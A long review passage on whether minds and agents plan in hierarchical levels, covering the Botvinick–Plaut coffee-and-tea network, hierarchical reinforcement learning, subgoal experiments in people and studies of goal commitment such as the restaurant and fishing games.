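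Psychologists have argued about the different question of whether the mind itself needs separate units for larger activities. Many models of routine action contain schemas, units that each represent a piece of behaviour, such as adding sugar, and activate the smaller units below them. The coffee-and-tea network in Botvinick and Plaut's *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004) performed its tasks without schemas.

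At each step, their network received the features of the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, and chose one of 19 actions, such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". A layer of 50 units between input and output also received its own previous activity, which was the network's only memory of earlier steps. Making coffee took up to 37 steps. It had four versions, depending on whether cream or sugar went in first and whether the sugar came from a packet or a bowl. Making tea took 20 steps when the sugar came from a packet, and the steps for adding sugar were the same as for coffee.

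The network learned by predicting the next action in correct sequences, over 20,000 passes through the training examples. Botvinick and Plaut then let it act by itself 300 times. It made no mistakes, even though the instruction to make coffee or tea, when there was one, appeared only at the first step. In the 100 runs with no instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times, and it always finished the drink it had started.

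It did this by "shading" its internal activity. While it added sugar, the 50 units went through nearly the same series of patterns for both drinks, with a slight shift that depended on the drink and was enough to determine what came next. In effect, the network had learned an enlarged state, with the current task encoded in the same units as everything else.

Shading also helps with routines that overlap only partly. Botvinick and Plaut imagine a waiter whose three regular customers take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls in their coffee. A modeller who uses schemas has to decide whether the waiter has one schema for adding sugar or several. A single schema can't vary the amount, and several schemas don't capture how much the routines have in common. A retrained network made all three coffees without errors, using similar patterns for the steps they shared.

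To imitate absent-mindedness, Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the loop. People tend to slip where several next actions are familiar, as when a man on his way to his car stopped in the porch and put on his gardening boots. The network is prone to errors at the same points. After adding sugar, it should go on to the cream or to drinking, depending on the task, and a little noise can turn one shaded pattern into the other. Botvinick and Bylsma also use the network to explain why slips cluster at decision points. With more noise, the network's errors resembled those of patients who have trouble with everyday sequences after brain damage.

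Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, compared the network with their own model, which has explicit schemas and goals. They objected to the network's proportions of errors and its trouble with substitutes, and they rejected the broader claim that schemas and goals have no causal role in routine behaviour. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that the critique mistook superficial implementation details for fundamental theoretical problems.

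Neither model fits all the errors. Botvinick and Plaut pointed out that Cooper and Shallice's earlier model needed special additions to repeat a whole subtask after doing something else, as some patients do. Its schemas were also built in, so it didn't explain how people acquire them. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* criticises Botvinick and Plaut's network for learning in an implausible way and not explaining why behaviour is directed at goals. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine when circumstances changed and were influenced by more than the usual order of steps.

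The network is good evidence that routine behaviour can look hierarchical without separate units for each level. It is weaker evidence about planning, because it learned to reproduce sequences and could not compare their results. Ten years later, Botvinick himself, writing with Weinstein, suggested that planning with options may hold "an indispensable key" to the scope and flexibility of human behaviour.

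### Whether hierarchy still helps artificial agents

If levels are as useful as the shortcut view implies, agents with levels should do better than flat ones. Researchers hoped for many years that hierarchical reinforcement learning would deliver this, but it has had limited practical success. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) reports that flat methods are "still overwhelmingly the tool of choice" when agents learn by acting in an environment.

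Their own hierarchical agent did beat flat ones at NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful human game takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns. An upper-level controller sets weights on five rewards, including ones for exploring, eating and finding better armour, and decides how long to keep those weights. A lower-level policy chooses the moves. The agent learned more slowly than the others at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps, and found one hard-to-reach branch of the dungeon about twice as often as the next best agent.

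Matthews and colleagues then varied the controller's discount rate to test whether it helped by looking further ahead. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value, while at 0.9995 a reward 2,000 steps away keeps the same share. The setting made little difference. Even with a rate close to 0.99, the hierarchical agent did better than a flat agent with a rate of 0.9995. Adding more kinds of reward generally did help, so the researchers think the benefit came from the agent trying more varied behaviour.

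This finding is evidence against the usual view of hierarchy, in which the upper level handles the long term, but it comes from one game and one method. Other recent work supports the usual view better. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) studies agents that learn from recorded data. As tasks get longer, the rule linking each situation to the best action can become more complicated and harder to learn. Splitting that rule into one policy that picks subgoals and another that picks actions makes each part simpler, and it substantially improved how well learning scaled on difficult tasks.

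Hierarchical systems show a similar advantage in robotics. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compares a flat model that turns images and instructions directly into movements with systems that add a planner above it. Over five trials on a real robot, the best system with a planner placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly, a simpler system with a planner placed 9, and the flat model placed 3. The trials were few, but the gap between the two systems with planners suggests that much depends on how engineers connect the levels.

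An agent can also learn from a hierarchy and then act without one. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes a way to train a flat policy to imitate a hierarchical one, so that it can act without first choosing a subgoal. Someone who studied only the finished agent would find no separate planner, even though it learned from a hierarchical policy.

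### Longer units inside a next-step predictor

Language models are the most successful systems that are flat in the sense that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their internal computation may or may not be flat. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, studied this question in much smaller models that predict an agent's next action.

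The agents in the training data had to visit coloured locations in a given order, either on a grid or by controlling the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The models were trained on the agents' observations and actions, but not their goals. In the grid version, the researchers could read an agent's current subgoal from the model's internal activity, with more certainty as the agent moved. They could also make the models head for a chosen subgoal by changing that activity. By switching between subgoals in the right order, they got the models to solve longer tasks than any in the training data.

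The researchers then gave the models new tasks that rewarded only completing the whole sequence. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which varies one action at a time, had about a one in a million chance of succeeding by chance, and it failed to learn. The researchers also tried adding a controller that chose among the longer units inside the model and kept each one going until it was time to switch. The controller had learned when to switch without anyone labelling the subgoals, and this version succeeded at a high rate.

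Persistence was essential. When the researchers made the controller choose afresh at every step, it began with a fairly high success rate but didn't improve. With fewer choices per attempt, it is easier to work out which of them led to the reward. An agent that sticks to its choices can therefore learn more from how they turn out, which is a practical reason for commitment even if deliberating takes no effort.

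The evidence for large language models is less direct. Kobayashi and colleagues cite one study that found compelling signs of planning in models writing rhyming poems, and another that found some information about the next four tokens in a model's internal activity. Their own experiments support the flat view's claim that nobody has to build levels into a model, but they also give modellers a reason to look for levels inside a model trained without them. However, the experiments turned up subgoals because the researchers had built every task out of them. A predictor trained on people would form such units only if people's behaviour contained them.

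## Do people plan in levels? Experiments on subgoals

Watching people act is not enough to show whether their behaviour contains such units, because a flat policy with an enlarged state can produce the same steps. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone with a sudden craving for an ice cream that only one shop in Lugo, Spain, makes. Most people say they would first look up a flight to Spain, and nobody starts with standing up and turning left. These answers suggest that people plan in levels, but people may describe their plans this way even if they make them differently.

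Experimenters have therefore looked for situations in which a particular kind of flat planner would behave differently from a hierarchical one. In most of these experiments, the flat planner has a map, plans its route one step at a time, and minimizes only the number of steps, so it rates two equally long routes the same.

### Thinking first of the bottleneck

In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) taught people the layout of small imaginary towns. Participants never saw a map and learned only which places were next to each other. Each town had two neighbourhoods joined by a bottleneck that every route between them passed through.

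In the first experiment, 40 people learned the layout of a town with ten places, then chose a site for a bus stop they could ride to from anywhere. After adjustment for chance, they made the two places at the bottleneck their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other places. They had clearly discovered the town's structure, but a flat planner who knew the map would also choose the bottleneck, because it is the best site for deliveries to unknown addresses.

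The next two experiments didn't mention a bus stop. In the second, ten people named either one place on the shortest route between two others, or all the places on it in any order. They usually named the bottleneck first, and Botvinick and Weinstein report that this happened even when other places came earlier on the route. A planner working forward from the start would think of the first step first. In the third experiment, 21 people judged whether a given place was on the shortest route, and they answered faster when it was the bottleneck. These results suggest that people planned the crossing first and the details later. However, the bottleneck is on every route between the neighbourhoods, so it is also the easiest answer for someone who is unsure of the rest.

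The last experiment avoids this problem. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The theory that Solway and colleagues were testing divides the puzzle into three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Some problems have two solutions with the same number of moves, one that crosses between regions once and one that crosses twice. A flat planner would have no preference between them. Of 35 participants, 17 mostly chose the solution with one crossing and 7 mostly chose the other.

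Botvinick and Weinstein describe an experiment by Wiener and Mallot in which people walking through a virtual environment also preferred the route that crossed fewer regions. A hierarchical planner accounts for both preferences. A flat model could explain the first by adding a slight dislike of moving the largest disk, but it would need a separate dislike of crossing regions to explain the second.

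Poorly chosen subgoals can slow learning. When Solway and colleagues gave a simulated agent subgoals in the corners of four rooms instead of at the doorways, it learned to find its way much more slowly than an agent with no subgoals. People therefore have to discover which subgoals are useful.

### Grouping places by how people use them

Tomov and colleagues propose that people do this by assuming that their surroundings fall into hidden clusters and working out what those clusters are. Their model uses Bayes' rule:

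P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) · P(H)

Here H is a way of grouping places into clusters, and D is what the person has observed. P(H) is how plausible the grouping is in advance, and it is higher when there are few clusters and none is too large. P(D | H) is how well the grouping fits the observations. The fit is better if places in the same cluster have many connections to each other and offer similar rewards, and if trips tend to start and end in the same cluster. The simulated person picks a grouping with a probability that matches its plausibility. They then plan a route from cluster to cluster and work out the individual steps only for the cluster they are in. They know only one link between any two clusters, so they can miss a shortcut, as the neuroscientist missed the fire door.

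To test the model, Tomov and colleagues had 87 people travel around a small subway network.

```
1 -- 2 -- 3 -- 4 -- 5 -- 6
|                        |
10 ---- 9 ------ 8 ----- 7
```

Participants repeatedly travelled from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, with random trips mixed in. According to the model, these trips should lead them to group stations 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10. They then had to go from 6 to 1. Both routes take five moves, but the upper one crosses one boundary between groups and the lower one crosses two. A flat planner, which ignores the groups, would have no preference, but 58 of the 87 participants set off along the upper route. Simple habit would have favoured the lower route, because participants had often finished a trip at station 7.

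A second experiment removed station 10, which made the lower route one move shorter. After similar training, 53 of 78 people still set off along the upper route. A comparison group that had practised only random trips didn't reliably choose the shorter route either, so people may have made this error because they didn't know the network well rather than because the clusters affected their planning.

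Tomov and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the whole map on the screen. This time 52 of 119 people (44 percent) set off the longer way after the misleading training, compared with 43 of 178 (24 percent) in two comparison groups. A flat planner who could see the map would always take the shorter route. The training still affected people's choices, but most people now set off the shorter way, and Tomov and colleagues suggest that people mix flat and hierarchical planning. This fits the shortcut view, since people need a shortcut less when they can compare two short routes by eye.

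Rewards had a weaker effect. In another experiment, 174 people moved around a network of gold mines in which neighbouring mines often paid the same amount. When told which mine to go to, 102 of them chose the route that crossed fewer boundaries between groups of equally paying mines. They earned nothing from the mines they passed on the way, so what those mines paid should not have affected their route.

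### Weighing a plan against the effort of making it

Neither of these models includes the work involved in a particular method of planning. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, make this work part of the value of a subgoal. In simplified notation, the value of heading for subgoal z from place s is:

R(s, z) = E[ −(length of the route) − (time spent planning it) ]

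E is an average, because some methods of planning produce different routes on different occasions. The value of a whole trip from s to a goal g is then:

V(s) = max over z of [ R(s, z) + V(z) ]

The planner can choose z from its set of subgoals or go straight for g, and V(g) is 0. In one of their examples, someone wants to go from work to the post office and often stops at a café on the way to work. Suppose the direct route is 10 blocks long and takes 30 units of planning, so it is worth −40. The route to the café is 4 blocks long and takes 2 units to plan, and the route from there to the post office is 8 blocks long and takes 9 units to plan. Going by the café is worth −6 − 17 = −23, so it is the better plan even though the walk is two blocks longer.

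Correa and colleagues assume that people use one set of subgoals for all the different trips they make in the same surroundings. The best set is the one with the highest average V across all the trips a person might have to make.

The best subgoals also depend on how the person plans. One method, called iterative deepening, tries all one-step routes, then all two-step routes, and so on. A subgoal halfway along the route saves a great deal of this work. A planner that wanders at random until it finds the goal does worse with a subgoal, because it would probably have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

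Earlier experiments mostly used maps with obvious bottlenecks, for which the rival theories make the same predictions. Correa and colleagues instead drew 30 eight-place networks at random from 1,676 suitable ones. They analysed data from 806 people, after excluding those who took very inefficient routes. Each person learned one network by making 30 longer trips, with short ones in between. The places appeared in random positions around a circle, so distances on the screen gave no clue to the route. Participants then answered questions about ten trips, including which place they would set as a subgoal. They could click on the goal itself if they would not use one.

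The table compares how well several accounts predicted the answers to this question. The score measures the improvement over random guessing, so higher is better.

| Account | What makes a place a likely subgoal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | It is on many of the shortest routes between other places | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | It keeps routes and planning short | 5,183 |
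| Planning cost, breadth-first search | The same, for a planner that remembers every place it has considered | 4,413 |
| Solway and colleagues | It is on the edge of a region that makes solutions easy to find and reuse | 3,930 |
| Tomov and colleagues | It is on the edge of an inferred cluster | 3,679 |
| Memory | The person has visited it often | 3,223 |
| Planning cost, random wandering | It shortens an aimless search | 687 |

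Betweenness centrality did best, but its predictions are much like those of planning cost with iterative deepening, and it takes far less computation. People would need some rule of thumb like this, because working out the ideal subgoals by brute force takes more effort than solving the original problem. Participants probably didn't calculate centrality exactly, since that means finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, and it is unknown how they estimated it.

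The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two theories. They divide a map into regions, and there is no agreed way to turn a boundary between regions into a single subgoal. Their lower scores may partly reflect how Correa and colleagues chose to do this.

The experiment is better evidence of which subgoals people name than of whether they use them. When several routes were equally short, the route a person had taken earlier passed through the subgoal they later named 75.4 percent of the time. A flat planner choosing among those routes at random would have passed through it 70.5 percent of the time. The difference is reliable but small, perhaps because the questions came minutes after the trips. The instructions had also suggested that setting subgoals might be helpful, so the results can't show how many people would have set them unprompted.

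People may arrive at these subgoals without calculating how much computation planning takes. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports that human-like preferences for subgoals emerged in neural networks as they learned to navigate graphs. Like the network that made coffee and tea, these networks are a reason not to infer a particular mechanism from behaviour that looks hierarchical.

### Two key presses as one unit

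People may also group movements into sequences. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) had 15 people play 270 rounds of a two-stage game. In each round, the player pressed one of two keys, saw one of two slot machines, and then pressed one of the same two keys again for a chance to win money. The first key pressed led to its usual machine 70 percent of the time, and the chances of winning kept changing.

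Suppose a player presses left, gets the red machine, presses right and wins. In the next round they press left again but get the blue machine. Dezfouli and Balleine compare two accounts of what the player does next. In a flat architecture, the player chooses afresh at each stage, by calculation or habit, so winning on the red machine gives them no reason to press right on the blue one. In a hierarchical architecture, they may have combined "left, right" into one unit, in which case they will tend to press right again whichever machine appears.

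Participants tended to repeat the second press on a different machine, but only if they had won the previous round and had also repeated the first press. If they had just learned that the right key was lucky, they would have repeated it after a different first press too. They were also faster when they repeated the whole winning pair of presses. A statistical comparison favoured the hierarchical family of models with a probability of 0.99.

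This is good evidence that people use units longer than a single press, but these units are not quite options, which can respond to each new state. Dezfouli and Balleine point out that a hierarchy of options would predict the same second presses as the flat architecture, because the player would take the new machine into account. Their participants seem to have run through both presses without doing so. Such a unit might explain how the neuroscientist types a familiar word, but not how she keeps adjusting a paragraph to suit a grant application.

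### Setbacks on the way to a subgoal

Other researchers have looked for subgoals in brain activity. In theories of learning, a prediction error is the difference between how well things were expected to go and how well they are going. Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, looked for prediction errors about a subgoal when the prospects for the final goal had not changed.

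Participants steered a truck to a package and then took the package to a house. Sometimes the package jumped before the truck reached it. Suppose it starts 4 units from the truck and 6 from the house, and jumps to a place 7 from the truck and 3 from the house. The whole journey is still 10 units long, so a flat learner should register no error. A hierarchical learner should register a setback, because its current subgoal is now further away. For comparison, the package sometimes jumped without changing either distance.

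Nine people played while the researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. The setbacks produced a signal similar to the one that follows a disappointing reward. In a brain-scanning experiment with 30 people, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, increased with the size of the setback. In another with 14 people, the package sometimes jumped closer to the truck. Activity then increased in the right nucleus accumbens but not the left. The nucleus accumbens is part of a region that often responds to unexpectedly good rewards.

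A flat learner could produce the same signals if people found picking up the package rewarding in itself. To test this, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues asked 22 other people to choose between two packages at different distances. The participants strongly preferred the shorter total journey, but the distance to the package had no measurable effect on their choices. If picking it up had been rewarding, they should have preferred the package they could reach sooner. This is some of the best evidence for the shortcut view's claim that a subgoal can guide people even when they don't want it for its own sake.

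The brain evidence has become harder to interpret since then. In *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues scanned 30 people during a task in which the package sometimes jumped closer. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the area that had responded to setbacks, increased in response to this good news. So the activity isn't limited to setbacks, and it may mark any change that matters for the subgoal. They found no reliable response in the nucleus accumbens. In a second experiment, the prospects for the goal and the subgoal changed together, and the medial prefrontal activity reflected only the goal.

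Mas-Herrero et al. (2019) conclude that the cognitive and neural nature of hierarchy in people is "yet to be determined". The scans are consistent with planning in levels, but the choices people made between equally long routes are easier to interpret.

### Closer to everyday life

Recent studies have used more natural tasks. *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements* (2026) compares people's reaching movements with two models that differ only in whether they plan a sequence in levels, which makes it a fairer test than most. The flat model could not explain many of the movements. *Planning to be incremental* (2025) reports meaningful clustering in how people describe scenes, a task closer than reaching to what the neuroscientist does when she writes a paragraph.

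In *Social wayfinding in virtual reality* (2026), groups of 22 and 20 people hurried across a crowded station waiting room to a gate, passing through gaps in two rows of moving people. The researchers treat the rows as subgoals. This task is more lifelike than a ring of stations, but any planner would have to get through both rows, so passing them is not evidence of planning in levels. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its participants turned pictures into abstract codes and later into sequences of responses. They encoded the rules hierarchically, but the researchers had built a hierarchy into the task.

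*Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) describes a large study in which people were better at navigating virtual mazes with the same general structure as the place where they grew up. This suggests that everyday experience can form planning habits that last for years, though those habits may not be hierarchical.

Koszeghy and Passecker (2026), in *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, propose that separate but connected brain circuits keep people engaged with goals, strategies and actions. They cite two patients who received electrical stimulation through electrodes in the ventral striatum, the part of the brain that contains the nucleus accumbens. Both spoke about something they wanted to do within about a minute of the stimulation being switched on. One said he had never visited Cologne Cathedral and planned to go, which he did the next day. The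 other said she wanted to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime from 12 years before. If the stimulation caused these remarks, it affected particular goals and not just movement or mood. But these are two anecdotes, and a patient in Cologne might well think of visiting the cathedral without stimulation.

### From eight places to a career

In the second half of their training, participants in Correa and colleagues' experiment finished the longer trips in under eight seconds on average. They had little time to forget what they were doing, lose interest or discover that the goal was a mistake, all of which can happen during the months a person spends applying for a grant.

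The experimenters also supplied the goal and a fixed network of places, so participants only had to find a way through it. The neuroscientist, by contrast, has to decide what to study before she can plan how to study it, and her results will change which experiments are possible. It is also much less clear when someone has understood memory well enough than when a traveller has reached station 1, and Tenenbaum's argument about vague ends applies to goals like understanding memory.

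Solway et al., Tomov et al. and Correa et al. all limited their models to two levels, mainly to keep the calculations manageable. The models could be extended to more levels, but finding that people use subgoals on a short trip is not evidence that the same process connects a key press to a paragraph, a grant and a career. The higher levels might work differently. A person can keep a subgoal in mind for a few seconds, but over several years they also depend on calendars, contracts and colleagues who remind them what they agreed to do.

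We can't learn much about commitment from graph tasks either, because each trip starts afresh, like the rounds of a two-stage task. Nobody else relies on the traveller's plan, and dropping a subgoal has no lasting consequences. Someone may think of the bottleneck first and still be ready to abandon it as soon as they notice another route.

These tasks are least informative about the activity view. Participants had no reason to care about picking up a package on a screen, so it isn't surprising that they chose packages only by the length of the whole journey. A fair test would need participants who already valued the activity, as the neuroscientist may value running her own experiments.

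## Do people keep to a chosen goal when another becomes better?

The neuroscientist may have half written her application when a slightly better project turns up. A reward maximiser in her place would switch as soon as the new project promised more reward, but Bratman expects her to carry on unless she has good reason to reconsider. Several experiments have tested whether people switch or carry on.

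### Two restaurants and a hidden push

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had 50 students at Zhejiang University in China play a game on a 15 × 15 grid. Each player used the arrow keys to steer a hungry character to either of two restaurants equally far from the start. The instructions asked players to reach one quickly and in as few steps as possible, and didn't mention choosing a restaurant in advance or sticking to it. Players also knew that each step had a 10 percent chance of landing the character on a nearby square they hadn't chosen.

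At first the character could walk towards both restaurants at once. In the tenth and last round, when the player first took a step towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program moved the character one square in the opposite direction. Suppose the character was six steps from both restaurants when the player turned left. The push put it seven steps from the left restaurant and five from the right one, so continuing to the left one would take two more steps than switching.

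Of the 50 players, 35 went to their first restaurant anyway. When asked afterwards, none of the 50 had noticed anything different about the last round. Cheng and colleagues also ran that round 50 times with a Boltzmann-rational MDP model that valued both restaurants equally, and it went to the nearer one every time.

Each player had only one such round, but the genuine accidents in the first nine rounds gave similar results. When an accident left the character equally far from both restaurants, players kept to their first choice in 30 of 41 cases and the model in 26 of 52. In the few cases where an accident left the other restaurant closer, players kept to their first choice 12 times out of 14 and the model never did.

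This is strong evidence against a planner that uses only the current square and the two rewards, but it doesn't rule out a flat model in which the chosen restaurant is part of the state.

### Closing off the other option

In a second experiment, 20 students played almost 300 rounds on maps with barriers. On most maps they came to a crossroads where one path led to only one of the restaurants and the other kept both within reach. The paths were equally efficient, so a reward maximiser would have no preference. Cheng and colleagues varied how many steps players took before the crossroads.

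| Steps before the crossroads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the path to only one restaurant | 43% | 44% | 65% | 86% | 80% |

The first two figures are not reliably different from half. But in an online repeat with 31 people, only 34 percent took the path that led to just one restaurant when the crossroads came at the start, compared with 64 percent when it came after four steps. People seem to have kept their options open until they had decided, and then preferred a path that closed off the alternative. For another 30 people, the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that either path led to both. The preference disappeared, so the layout of the barriers doesn't explain it.

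A third experiment tested whether people settle on their next goal before they have reached the current one. Twenty students played a game like Pac-Man in which there were always two dots to eat. Whenever a player ate one, a new one appeared, so a player on the way to one dot could already plan to eat the other next. When the old and new dots were equally far away, players chose the old one about 57 percent of the time. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average instead of 405.

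Players had some attachment to their plans, but they usually gave them up to save five steps. When the old dot was five steps further away than the new one, they still went to it 17 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the new dot when it was five steps further away.

### Playing beside someone else

In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, the same group (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues) later repeated the restaurant game with different partners. They ran four experiments with 50 people in each. The last round again included the hidden push.

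| Setting | Kept to the first restaurant | Average extra steps in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% | 1.24 |
| Sharing the map with a computer-controlled character that players took for a person | 88% | 1.88 |
| Sharing the map with another player | 92% | 2.48 |
| Playing alone, with someone reading a book in the room | 86% | 1.88 |

Players who had company persisted much more, even when the other person was only reading. The 56 percent for people playing alone is lower than the 70 percent in the original experiment, which shows how rough these figures are when each person has only one critical round.

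Players who shared a map also tended to avoid each other's restaurants, although the researchers had told them it didn't matter if they chose the same one. They ended up at a different restaurant from the computer-controlled character in 70 percent of rounds, and from another person in 66 percent. When the computer-controlled character turned towards a restaurant first, players usually went to the other one. In the 29 rounds where the player turned first, the two ended up at different restaurants about as often as chance would predict. Cheng and colleagues compare players' avoidance to leaving a parking space for a driver who is already heading towards it.

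### Attention narrows as the goal gets closer

Each round of the restaurant game lasts a few seconds, and players have little progress to lose. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) used a game in which progress builds up. Thirty people filled fishing nets with octopus, crab or fish. Each turn offered some quantity of each, but a net could hold only one kind, so switching meant emptying it. Only full nets earned a reward.

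Suppose a net can hold 100 units and already contains 60 of crab. If the game offers 20 units of crab a turn and 30 of fish, the player needs two more turns to finish with crab but four to start again with fish, so the player should stay with crab even though the fish offer is larger. If the crab offer falls to 5 units a turn, finishing with crab would take eight turns, so the player should empty the net and switch to fish. The real game was harder because the offers kept changing.

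The model that best described players' choices simulated future offers and chose whichever catch was likely to fill the net soonest. But players stayed with their current catch longer than this model would have, and this bias grew as the net filled up.

In a separate session, Holton and colleagues added a memory task between turns. Symbols for the three catches flashed on the screen, and players clicked where each had been. The task had no effect on the fishing, but players were faster and more accurate with the symbol for their current catch. Their accuracy for that symbol also improved the longer they pursued the catch. People with a stronger bias toward the current catch's symbol had also persisted more in the first session, with a correlation of 0.50.

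As a net filled up, players responded less to a fall in the current offer and to a rise in another offer, but their response to the other offer weakened faster. If the same thing happens over months, the neuroscientist will be quicker to notice that her own project is failing than that a better one has turned up.

Brain scans linked this persistence to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Its activity tracked how full the net was even between decisions, and did so more closely in people who persisted more. Holton and colleagues then tested 23 people with brain damage. The five with damage in this region were less biased towards persisting, and they filled their nets faster than the other patients, so they were probably not just choosing more randomly. Five patients is a small group, but the result suggests that the region helps to cause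 persistence and that persisting so much was a mistake in this game.

### When switching loses nothing

In the fishing game, people might persist because they don't want to throw away a half-full net. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, removed this reason by letting players keep their progress when they switched. Players collected cat, hat and car tokens, and chose in each round which kind to try for. Seven tokens of one kind made a complete suit, which earned points towards a cash bonus.

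In a typical block of 30 rounds, one kind had an 80 percent chance of producing a token and the others had a 20 percent chance. In the next block, a different kind was best. Players knew the chances would change but had to find out which kind was now best.

Suppose a player has five cat tokens and no hat tokens when hats become the best suit. Getting the last two cats, at a 20 percent chance per round, takes 10 rounds on average, while getting seven hats at 80 percent takes 8.75. The player should switch to hats and can come back for the last two cats later. In the first two experiments, with 44 and 49 people, players usually preferred the suit they had made the most progress on when another was the better choice under a forward-looking model. As a result, they completed fewer suits than that model.

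Some of them may not have realised how much better the other suit was. In another version, Aenugu and O'Doherty told 67 people the chances in each block, but not which suit was best. These players did better and favoured the most advanced suit less, but still too much.

Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this with a model based on momentum. In simplified form, it is:

value of a goal = fraction completed × recent rate of progress + a small adjustment for that goal

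When the player has five of seven cats and the rate is 0.2, cat has a momentum of about 0.14. Hat has no momentum until the player gets the first token, however good its prospects are, so the player has little reason to start on it. The player also learns the rates gradually from experience, so when cat stops being the best kind, the player still remembers its rate as high and is even slower to switch.

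The momentum model fitted people's choices better than several alternatives, including the forward-looking model with imperfect learning. In a further experiment, the suits needed four, six and eight tokens. A player with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens for either suit, but has completed 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the cars. The momentum model, which uses these percentages, again fitted best, but it didn't describe everyone. Some players, especially among those who knew the chances, seemed to look for the best kind of token and stay with it until the block ended. Aenugu and O'Doherty also mention that people might commit to a suit for a fixed number of rounds, which AI researchers would call an option, but they did not test this.

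### What children do

*Intention beyond desire* describes a study that involved almost no planning, from Chu and Schulz's *Because I want to* (2022). Adults and children aged four to six watched cartoons and chose between two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. They tended to keep to their choice even when it turned out to demand more than the other. Chu and Schulz suggest that adopting a goal is rewarding in itself, because a person immediately learns what to do and how. This explanation is close to the activity view, but it focuses more on the value of having a goal than on the activity of pursuing it.

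Children may start committing to future goals at a later age than to current ones. In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied 50 children in Hangzhou and found that six-year-olds committed to partial plans but five-year-olds did not. The two studies are compatible because keeping to a current goal is different from settling on the next one in advance. Children who were better at preparing their attention for what was coming also committed more (correlation 0.40), so planning ahead may depend on a skill still developing at that age.

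### A mistake about sunk costs

People make a sunk-cost error when they treat time, money or effort they can't get back as a reason to continue. The fishing game fits this explanation best, because players became more biased as they put more into a net. But a fuller net is also closer to the reward, so persistence is a mistake only when it exceeds what is optimal under the model.

Sunk costs explain the restaurant game less well. Until the player turned towards one restaurant, every step had led equally towards both, and the push more than undid the one step that favoured the first. In the token game, players keep their progress, so it isn't a sunk cost. They also often went back to the most advanced suit after leaving it, which they wouldn't do if they were only reluctant to switch. Players of this game generally give past progress too much weight, whether or not they would lose it.

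Persistence isn't always a mistake. When an accident left the two restaurants equally far away, keeping to the first took no extra steps. A player who had already chosen the first had no reason to choose again, like Bratman's traveller who has decided on the cab.

### Saving the effort of thinking again

The MDP model in the restaurant game had no penalty for reconsidering, whereas people have to spend effort on it. Like Bratman's theatre-goer, they have reason to reconsider only when switching would save enough to justify that effort. This fits the result that most players gave up the old dot when it was five steps further away. A fairer comparison would use a model that also has a penalty for replanning.

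Cheng and colleagues doubt that people persist only to save effort, because comparing two routes on an open grid is easy. But the benefit of switching was also tiny. Two key presses take about a second, and the bonus for playing efficiently was 5 yuan, or less than a dollar. These experiments can't show whether people would persist if they had more to lose.

Two of the results are harder to explain by effort. If people take the path to one restaurant because it leaves them less to think about, they should also take it when the crossroads comes at the start, but they tended to avoid it then. People also persisted more when someone was reading in the room, though the reader's presence didn't make the routes harder to compare. The reader doesn't seem to have distracted them much, since in the first nine rounds they took about as many extra steps as people playing alone.

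### Being predictable to other people

People who stick to their goals are easier to work with, and this may be why company makes them more persistent. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, propose that people act as if someone were watching even when they are alone. In their model, the player imagines an observer who guesses the destination from each step. Once the observer would find one restaurant sufficiently more likely than the other, the player usually commits to it and from then on maximises:

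reward = value of reaching the chosen restaurant + α × clarity of the next position

The clarity of a position is the probability that a player heading for the chosen restaurant would move to that position, divided by the sum of that probability and the corresponding probability for a player heading for the other restaurant. If the first player would move there 60 percent of the time and the second 20 percent of the time, the clarity is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The weight α sets how much clarity matters.

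This model tended to choose the path to one restaurant, much as people did. That match is weak evidence, because the researchers had adjusted two of the model's parameters to fit the five crossroads figures. Stronger evidence comes from a test with the same settings, in which a push left both restaurants equally far away. The model returned to its first restaurant 90 percent of the time, and 19 of 20 players in the human experiment had done the same.

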